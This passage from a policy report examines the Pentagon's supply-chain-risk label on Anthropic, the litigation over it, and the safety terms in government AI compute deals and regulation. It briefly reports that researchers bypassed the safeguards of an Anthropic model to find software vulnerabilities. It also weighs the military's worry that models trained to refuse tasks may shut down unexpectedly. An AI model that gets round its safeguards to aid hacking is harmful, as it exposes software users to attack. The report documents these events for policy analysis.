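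For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these two limits as a problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, one of four agreements with AI laboratories. That autumn, in talks about a new military platform, it told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this demand general policy by instructing the Pentagon to put an any-lawful-use term into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that one threat implied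 that the company was a danger to national security, while the other implied that it was essential to it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing its result. His under secretary, Emil Michael, was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

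In a four-page memo, Michael had justified the label by saying that Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, might change the model in the middle of a war, and had become hostile in the press. He also said that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to news reports that Anthropic gave the court, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

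### One supplier, two laws

Hegseth used two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that followed a 2010 Senate report on attacks through suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
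| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" an information technology product |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result so far | Blocked on 26 March, struck down on 27 August | Upheld by two judges to one on 25 September |

The Pentagon does not have to disclose whom it labels under section 3252, but Just Security found no public record of any earlier case.

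Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had not given it a hearing first. She also found that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had hidden access to models in military use. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin left the Pentagon free to pick another supplier, but blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

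Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Pentagon, the D.C. Circuit held that this could be a supply chain risk even if the company meant well. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that the 2018 definition of such a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

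Anthropic had replied that it had no remote off switch. The judges thought this missed the point, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic decides how each one behaves. They also refused to require a search for milder measures, such as checking each contractor's use of Claude.

The different wording explains part of the split. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was retaliating for public criticism, while the majority in Washington thought it was responding to a refused contract term. The government can note that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty until he refused the term. In Anthropic's favor, the limits had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain risk before March. Michael's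 email of 4 March is also hard to explain if he believed Anthropic might sabotage its model.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate, deceptive acts because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage. She thought Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the record of Congress's debates points to different threats from the ones the majority drew from dictionary definitions.

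Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a law against tampering, but the words "any person" are broad, and judges usually defer to the government on national security. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label, weighing the military's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

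On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's decision. The case was still open in November, and for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

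### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The Pentagon argues that a company should not be able to forbid the military from doing what the law allows, since nobody elected the company. The appeals court majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (quoted by Stanciuc, 2026, in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier that takes the work, becomes critical to a mission and keeps control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

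By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack cannot wait for that approval. The problem would be worse with several suppliers, each setting its own limits. If a targeting system ran on five companies' models, an officer might have to know which model was in use before knowing what it was allowed to do.

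Anthropic argues that it knows how Claude fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and that it was not second-guessing military operations. A helicopter maker states a maximum load for much the same reason. Anthropic also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, so it was not trying to hold the military to its terms.

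This argument is much stronger for the limit that depends on whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer than for the limit on mass surveillance. Telling them apart is a technical matter, and Anthropic has better evidence about it than almost anyone. The company expected the answer to change as models improve. Mass surveillance is mainly a political matter. Anthropic did give one technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main objection was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

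That objection is reasonable. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy records of where millions of phones have been. The agency would once have needed a team of analysts to work out one person's habits from those records, and a model could do it for everyone in them. But an AI developer has no special authority to decide how much surveillance a country should accept. Congress does, and the public could hold its members to account for that decision.

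Anthropic also had less power than the word "veto" suggests. The limits for Claude Gov existed only in contracts. Lin found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce the limits technically, or change or shut down a model after delivery. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might never have known. Lin's findings rest on Anthropic's own evidence, but the government did not rebut it.

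The government's worry about the next version of Claude is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic could train it to refuse more tasks and the refusals might show up only in battle. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, which should catch the obvious refusals but might miss a rare one. The same worry applies to every laboratory that trains its model to refuse things, but the government singled out only Anthropic.

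### The limits in "any lawful use"

When a contract allows any lawful use, the limits come from statutes, the laws of war and the Pentagon's own policies, and no longer from the supplier. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons or waive the reviews the directive requires. The contract may therefore come to allow uses that the Pentagon restricted when the supplier signed, even if its wording stays the same.

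The Pentagon's lawyers are also the first to decide what is lawful. A court could normally correct them, but most people hurt by a military operation cannot sue. Secrecy makes suing harder still, because someone who does not know that the government used AI to watch them has little basis for a lawsuit.

A use can also be legal but far beyond the model's abilities. No law forbids asking a chatbot to plan a convoy's route through a minefield, for example. A contract term that allows any lawful use settles who decides on such a use, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the model is good enough for it.

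### What the other laboratories accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. Under the January instruction, any new contract with OpenAI, Google or xAI should contain a term allowing any lawful use. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". This is weak evidence about how well the safeguards function, because Amodei was describing a competitor that had just won the work. Lin's findings of fact contain almost nothing about what OpenAI, Google or xAI signed.

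The contract, not announcements, determines whether a laboratory's safeguards bind the government. A published usage policy binds the Pentagon only if the contract includes it. Even then, a term allowing any lawful use would probably override any part of the policy that bans something legal. A promise not to use a model for surveillance "where the law forbids it" would add very little to existing law. For the safeguards to matter, the contract would need a ban that still applies if the law or the Pentagon's policy changes, and some way for the laboratory to find out about a breach.

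Technical safeguards may work without the Pentagon's agreement, whether a laboratory trains its model to refuse a task or runs a filter on its own servers. But the D.C. Circuit treated this kind of control as the source of the risk. On its reasoning, a rival whose safety layer could stop a military user might fit the definition better than Anthropic, which could not enforce its limits on Claude Gov.

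The Pentagon may never apply the supply-risk label to a supplier it gets on with. If so, a company's safeguards are secure only while officials like the company. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description fits every large model.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. In Lin's court, 38 people from large AI companies said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

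### What an objection costs

Suppliers often lose contracts, and a buyer's ability to go elsewhere usually improves accountability. The Pentagon could have let Anthropic's agreement lapse and bought from OpenAI, but the law blog Notice & Comment notes that the Pentagon did not use these ordinary procurement channels. Just Security usefully distinguishes between an operational judgement, such as keeping Claude out of military systems, which deserves a lot of deference, and a legal sanction that pressures other companies to avoid the supplier.

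Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least two billion, the projected loss was at least twenty times the value of a year of the contract. The estimate comes from a company in a lawsuit, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage. A smaller laboratory that reads those figures may still decide not to risk a similar dispute, even if its own losses might be lower.

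More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the label, many of them unsure whether they could still use Claude. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government's lawyers later accepted in court that the section 3252 label would not stop a contractor from using Claude commercially, or even from using it to write software for a national security system. The customers who left in March had acted on Hegseth's broader announcement, which had barred all business with the company.

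The executive's question to Palantir is the most worrying part of the case for safety. Michael cited it as a reason to distrust Anthropic, and the court majority in Washington accepted that it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about the model's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Before the Pentagon imposed the label, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

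A developer often has to ask such questions to do its job. In the example of the bombed clinic, the developer needed to know what the prime contractor's screen showed to judge how dangerous its model's flaw was. After the Anthropic case, a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to ask as little as possible. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

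Private warnings will probably continue, because the government contractor defence gives suppliers a good reason to report known dangers to the programme office in writing. The majority also based its ruling on a refused contract term, so a supplier that signs the term and then reports faults should be fairly safe. Public refusals will probably become rarer. They are less useful to engineers than private reports, but voters and most members of Congress learned through them that the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law.

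### Who answers under an any-lawful-use term?

The Pentagon is clearly responsible for using the model properly. This is an improvement on the earlier arrangement, in which Anthropic's limits reached the military through agreements with companies such as Palantir, and each party could have read those limits differently after a disputed operation. The developer still has to deliver the model it promised and disclose the faults it knows about. Neither the Pentagon nor the developer is clearly responsible for judging whether a legal use is also safe.

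Independent checking is weaker without Anthropic, because the remaining testers are the Pentagon itself and the cloud companies it pays. Hegseth has also halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office. Anthropic was not a neutral inspector, since it had a reputation to protect and products to sell, but it did not need the mission to go ahead and was willing to lose the contract.

The Pentagon also has nearly all the facts. Claude Gov assigns and stores a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector general or a congressional committee could ask for them. This would be an easy way to check whether anyone had used the model for something it flagged as dangerous, without revealing the operation to the company or the public.

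Anthropic faced severe consequences within days for declining to sell, while a supplier whose model contributes to a mistaken strike may face none, because immunities protect military contractors. A company that compares the two would conclude that selling is safer.

Congress could require each supplier to list in writing the uses for which it does not trust its model, without giving it a veto over them. The Pentagon could go ahead with a listed use if a named official signed a waiver and told the congressional defence committees. Commanders would never have to phone the company. If the model then failed in the way the developer had predicted, investigators would know who had read the warning and accepted the risk. The law would also have to stop the Pentagon from treating an honest list as evidence of disloyalty, or suppliers would soon list very few uses. This rule would suit autonomous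 weapons better than surveillance, where Congress would have to decide for itself what the government may do to its own citizens.

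## What safety duties come with public-private compute deals?

Public-private compute deals carry almost no safety duties, judging by the published texts. Governments have signed partnerships with AI laboratories, supplied them with processors and endorsed their data centres, but have rarely required a safety test or an accident report in return. The binding duties come from general laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, and from powers a state holds over any company. The United States used one of those powers in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models, without a published standard for when a model is too dangerous to sell.

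### What Britain's memoranda promise

Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, with OpenAI in July and with Google DeepMind in December. None of the memorandums gives the company public money or computing power. The companies get closer contact with government departments, and the government gets help with its AI plans and some insight into the models.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the newest text and the strongest on safety. It runs for 36 months and provides for the AI Security Institute to get "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) only continues an existing research collaboration, and the memorandum with OpenAI mostly lists things the two sides "may" do.

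The Google memorandum does not define "priority", so the company could give the institute access to a model a month before release or on the day itself, and could leave out models it uses only internally. If the institute found that a new model helped amateurs break into hospital networks, Google could release it the next morning without breaching the memorandum. None of the three texts requires a test before release or a report after an accident, and none includes a provision on breach.

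The institute has a separate research agreement with the company. According to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the two will share data and publish papers together, including on how to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This should be good for the science, but researchers may find it awkward to criticise a company they publish with. The institute would do well to keep the staff who write papers with the company separate from those who test its models.

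The memoranda are meant to keep partnership separate from purchasing, but in practice this is hard to do. Google's states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts. Anthropic, however, describes its selection to build an assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website, as building on its memorandum. That isn't improper, since a company that already works with a department will know what its officials need. But the assistant will start by helping people find work, and each service of this kind that a company supplies makes it harder to replace. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raises a similar worry, that regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools may favour the company in policy decisions.

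### Where the state supplies the computing

South Korea, India and the US Department of Energy offer developers something more valuable than meetings, which is time on expensive processors.

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to build models that would not depend on foreign technology. The ministry offered them processors, data and help recruiting researchers, and planned to review them about every six months and drop the weaker ones. At the first review, in January 2026, it dropped NC AI for scoring too low and Naver Cloud because part of its model came from Alibaba in China.

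The Naver case shows that a government can be strict with one national champion when it has four others. But the ministry acted because Naver's model lacked originality, and it is uncertain whether it would have been as strict about a dangerous model. South Korea's safety duties come mainly from its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, which requires developers of the largest models to assess risks and prepare for accidents. These duties apply from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, probably far more than any of the five teams had used, so the state-funded models may not be subject to the strictest duties.

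India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. The mission has chosen twelve organisations to build Indian models. The first was Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, which got the use of 4,096 advanced Nvidia processors for six months. That is about 18 million processor-hours, worth about $36 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

Free or cheap computing would be a good way to enforce safety terms. The state supplies it hour by hour, so it could make each month's supply depend on the previous month's test results, or withhold a week's supply instead of ending the agreement. India's safety institute could help design the tests, but the government's AI guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary, and the developers' individual agreements do not seem to be public.

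President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy will combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for training AI models and automating research. A month later, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The order calls for security vetting and cybersecurity standards for outside partners, which should protect the data from theft. It does not require tests of what a model might do after training, though some of these models will help run experiments.

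| Deal | What the state gives | What the firm promises | Required safety test or incident report | Binding? | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic | Cooperation on public services | Continued research with the AI Security Institute | None | No | No term |
| UK and OpenAI | Cooperation; a possible role in data-centre zones | To explore sharing technical information | None | No | No term |
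| UK and Google DeepMind | Cooperation, but no money | "Priority" access to models for the institute | None; the institute gets access, but no test is compulsory | No | No term |
| South Korea's competition | Processors, data, help with recruitment | A strong model built from scratch | No incident report announced; reviews concentrate on performance and originality | The ministry can drop a team; full agreements not public | Loss of support, at least for breaking the originality rule |
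| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised processors | Models for Indian languages and needs | Individual terms not public | Not public | Not public |
| Genesis Mission | Federal computers and data | Technology and expertise | Security standards for partners; no model test in the order | The order binds the department; the firms' agreements are not public | Not public |
| Stargate (private) | Endorsement and an offer of help with power supply | Investment in data centres | None announced | No published agreement with the state | No published term |

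### Stargate and the word "backstop"

Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years, is different because private investors finance it. Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025 alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and offered to use emergency powers to help the data centres get electricity. An endorsement like this creates no safety duty, so the companies owe the public only what the law already requires.

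Private finance can still turn into a public risk. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. On 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make borrowing easier. She withdrew the word within hours. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

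David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models and that if one failed, others would take its place. This reasoning is more persuasive than a promise alone, but it would be weaker if all five had borrowed against the same demand forecast, since they might then fail together.

OpenAI's denial was also narrower than it sounded. Nine days before Friar spoke, the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. Altman also acknowledged that it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories. A tax credit costs the public money from the start but leaves the state with little to lose if the company later fails, whereas a guarantee may cost nothing for years but exposes the state to large losses if the company fails.

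Guaranteeing a laboratory's loans can give a government a financial reason to avoid enforcing safety rules against it. Suppose a government has guaranteed $100 billion of a laboratory's loans, and a regulator finds that the laboratory's main model is unsafe. Suspending the model would raise the chance of default from 10 to 15 percent. If lenders would recover nothing after a default, the suspension would add $5 billion to the treasury's expected losses. Officials who know this may only issue a warning.

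Public money has since become tied to the industry in other ways. Later that November, the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. In 2026, OpenAI reportedly considered offering the US government a 5 percent stake, which would be a much more direct link. In France, the state investment bank Bpifrance already owns shares in Mistral, the country's leading model developer.

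### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the EU AI Act

In autumn 2023, when EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, Europe's best-known model developers were Mistral, founded in Paris that year, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg in Germany. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. Both firms argued that the law should regulate the products and not the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral.

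In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy took much the same position. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. The governments reasonably worried that a new company with a few dozen employees could not handle as much paperwork as Google. But a hospital that buys a product built on Mistral's model cannot easily test the underlying model. Regulating only products would have put the safety duty on companies that knew less about the model than its developer did.

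The three governments lost on the main point. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that accompanies the Act gives developers two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, and ten days for a death.

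The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, that power began on 2 August 2026.

The champions' side got some of what it wanted. Developers who release a model openly, as Mistral often does, avoid some of the documentation requirements unless the model poses a systemic risk. Developers can also show that they comply by following the code of practice, which companies helped to shape. It is hard to know how much of this came from lobbying by two small firms, because the governments had their own reasons to want European AI and much larger American companies were also lobbying.

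The argument for protecting European independence soon looked weaker. In February 2024, weeks after the EU's governments approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Later that year, Aleph Alpha moved away from competing on large language models. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European model was not enough to make a business. If the negotiators had exempted foundation models for the sake of these two firms, much of the reason for the exemption would have disappeared within a year, while every American developer could still have used it.

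In July 2025 Mistral joined other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the EU AI Act, but it still signed the code of practice. The Act leaves a large gap by exempting systems used only for military purposes. The French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, so the safety duties for purely military systems depend on that agreement and on military rules.

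### How Washington got two models withdrawn

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

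Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they select with officials. All of this is voluntary. The order states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence, and it creates no rights enforceable in court.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model. Kahn (2026) reported that this included foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check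 its users' nationality quickly enough, so it turned off both models for everyone.

The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable returned to the public the next day. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter against the Amazon technique, and government researchers had tested the filter. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

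Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that they can run their own tests before a broad release.
- It will promptly tell them about serious misuse and ways around the safeguards.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary safety standard for the industry.

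These commitments go further than any of the British memoranda because they include a promise to report failures, but they still set no deadline in days and no penalty. Pressure from the Commerce Department got more from Anthropic in three weeks than Britain had got from three friendly partnerships. Because the promises are voluntary, however, Anthropic could weaken them once the pressure is off.

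On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, acting on a government request without waiting for an order. Altman told users that this was "bad news". The administration approved the broad launch in early July, according to Axios reporting cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### Is this a licence?

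Adam Conner, who wrote that article, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The government sets the standard, helps to choose the first users and influences when a company may sell to everyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June, so the idea has support beyond Trump's opponents on the left. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for Lawfare, repeated the argument in October and listed questions that the unpublished framework left open. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

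A ban on access for any foreign national would, on its face, have covered researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute. If the US government imposed such a ban on Google's models, the company could not give the institute the access described in its memorandum, and Britain would have no claim against Google.

This arrangement is not legally a licence, because a licensing statute forbids a sale without permission and the June order states the opposite. The government has also used export controls this way only against Anthropic. The best evidence for Conner's view is that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 with no published duty to do so, two weeks after seeing a rival lose its newest products overnight. "Licensing" fairly describes how things work in practice for the largest laboratories. But a proper licensing system sets out what applicants have to show and usually lets them appeal, and this arrangement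 does neither in public.

### Does unpublished leverage count as accountability?

The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September but that the government still declined to produce the key documents.

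Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index the government gave Protect Democracy, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI laboratories about which trusted partners may use a model early. The first message dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was complete, so officials were already clearing partners under unfinished rules.

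Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the details of the cyber test could help attackers or let developers train their models to score below the threshold, and the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. But the government could keep this information secret and still publish what developers must hand over, who decides, how long a decision may take and how to challenge it.

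The framework's secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small laboratory that cannot read the rules may have to guess at them or delay its model as a precaution. Knowing the rules gives the big laboratories one of the benefits of being a national champion, although the government has not named them as champions.

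By Bovens's definition, Anthropic was accountable in June, because it had to justify its safeguards to a government that could keep its models off the market. None of the British memoranda provides that much accountability. The arrangement does much less to make the government answer for its own decisions. The public can read Anthropic's account of why the controls were imposed and lifted, but Anthropic is not neutral, and outsiders cannot compare its account with the standard the officials used.

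This makes it impossible to rule out a bad motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the shutdown had more to do with the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic than with the model. Conner accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries that officials could use the same secrecy to favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested. He proposes that Congress give the executive a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This would preserve the speed that makes the leverage useful.

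Officials' unpublished leverage therefore holds the company accountable but is a poor way to make AI safer. A developer that does not know why officials blocked one model will struggle to avoid the same problem in the next, and its competitors learn even less. The June order also covers only cyber risks, so a model that gives dangerous medical advice would pass its test if it had little hacking ability.

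### Who answers for a publicly backed model?

Public-private compute deals seldom specify who is responsible for safety. They leave that responsibility with the developer by default, without defining what the developer must do. The EU AI Act handles this much better because it assigns duties to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the market. South Korea's law has the same advantage in principle, but its threshold may be too high to cover the country's own champions.

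The government bodies that check AI models are less independent than they appear. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on the laboratories to give it access to their models, and it belongs to the same department that signs the partnerships. In the United States, the NSA decides which models are dangerous at hacking, but it also breaks into foreign computer networks as part of its job. It may therefore judge a model it would like to use differently from how a purely protective agency would. The European Commission is further from the individual firms, though it also wants Europe to have successful AI companies.

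Governments have much more access to the leading models than they did a few years ago, through research partnerships, the AI Act or pressure on developers. Little of what they learn reaches the public, and the deals that involve the most public computing are among the least transparent. A ministry that supplies processors could publish each developer's safety terms and test results, perhaps after a delay to protect trade secrets.

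A British partner that stopped cooperating would lose only the partnership, whereas Naver lost its place over originality and Anthropic lost its newest products for almost three weeks. None of the three British memoranda mentions compensation or insurance. If criminals used a model trained on state-supplied processors to shut down a hospital, the hospital would have to claim under ordinary law. Its claim would probably be against criminals it could not find or a developer that blamed them. The ministry that supplied the processors would not normally have to compensate the hospital.

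## Do favoured firms turn out safer or less safe?

The safety of favoured firms has been measured well only outside AI. In China's hazardous industries, companies with a former senior official among their top executives had two to three times as many deaths per employee as other companies, probably because inspectors left them alone. But favoured firms also tend to be large and well funded, and China's large state coal mines had far fewer deaths per tonne than its small ones. The published ratings of AI developers cover too few state-backed firms to show whether favoured developers are safer.

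### Deaths at politically connected firms

In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang counted workplace deaths at publicly traded Chinese companies from 2008 to 2013, in industries such as coal mining, chemicals, metals and construction. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its city, or had held a provincial or central government post of at least that rank. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. For a company with 10,000 employees, that is roughly one death every 14 months instead of one every four years.

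These averages overstate the effect of the connection, because connected companies were also larger and the state owned more of their shares. After allowing for size, industry, province and state ownership, Fisman and Wang still found about 0.05 more deaths a year per 1,000 employees at connected companies.

They then compared each company's deaths in years with a connected executive to its deaths in years without one. Suppose a chemical company employs a former vice-mayor until 2010, when he leaves for another job. Its plants, products and province are the same in 2011 as in 2009, so they can't explain a fall in deaths. Among companies that gained or lost a connected executive, the gap was again about 0.05, or more than twice as many deaths per employee in the connected years.

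A weakness of this method is that fatal accidents also cause connected executives to leave. A connected company had a 64 percent chance of still being connected a year later if nobody had died, but only 45 percent after a fatal accident. A company that had one unlucky year and then dismissed its executive would look dangerous while connected and safe afterwards, which may inflate the result somewhat. However, the comparison between different companies doesn't depend on departures, and it shows a gap of similar size.

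Connected companies would also seem more dangerous if they reported deaths more honestly than others. Fisman and Wang therefore looked separately at accidents that killed three or more people, which are hard to hide. The rate of such accidents was more than three times as high at connected companies as at others. An earlier draft, Fisman and Wang (2013), reported a fivefold gap in death rates, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

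The likely explanation is that inspectors avoid well-connected companies until somebody dies. In years without deaths, newspapers reported major safety violations at 4.6 percent of unconnected companies and at none of the connected ones, although chance could explain a difference that small. In years with deaths, the rate was about 16 percent for both groups. Investors seemed to expect the protection to end, since connected companies' shares fell about 8 percent further than others' in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. But in 19 of the 26 cases where a company lost its connection in the year after a death, the connected executive moved to a senior job elsewhere.

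### When an official's promotion depends on safety

Some Chinese provinces weakened this protection with "no safety, no promotion" rules, which denied promotion to officials who missed the local target for workplace deaths. Guangdong adopted the first in 2005, and 11 of China's 31 provincial authorities still had none in mid-2014. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86 percent at connected companies and by 30 percent at unconnected ones. After Fisman and Wang adjusted for other differences, connected companies in provinces with the rules were about as safe as unconnected ones.

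The provinces chose whether to adopt the rules, and those with a lot of coal mining were more likely to adopt them, so something other than the rules may explain part of the improvement. Officials whose careers depend on a death count also have a reason to hide deaths.

In provinces with the rules, connected companies paid pollution fines much less often than other companies, while elsewhere there was no clear difference. Fisman and Wang suspect that the rules led connected companies to use their influence to avoid pollution controls instead.

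### When the government owns the facility

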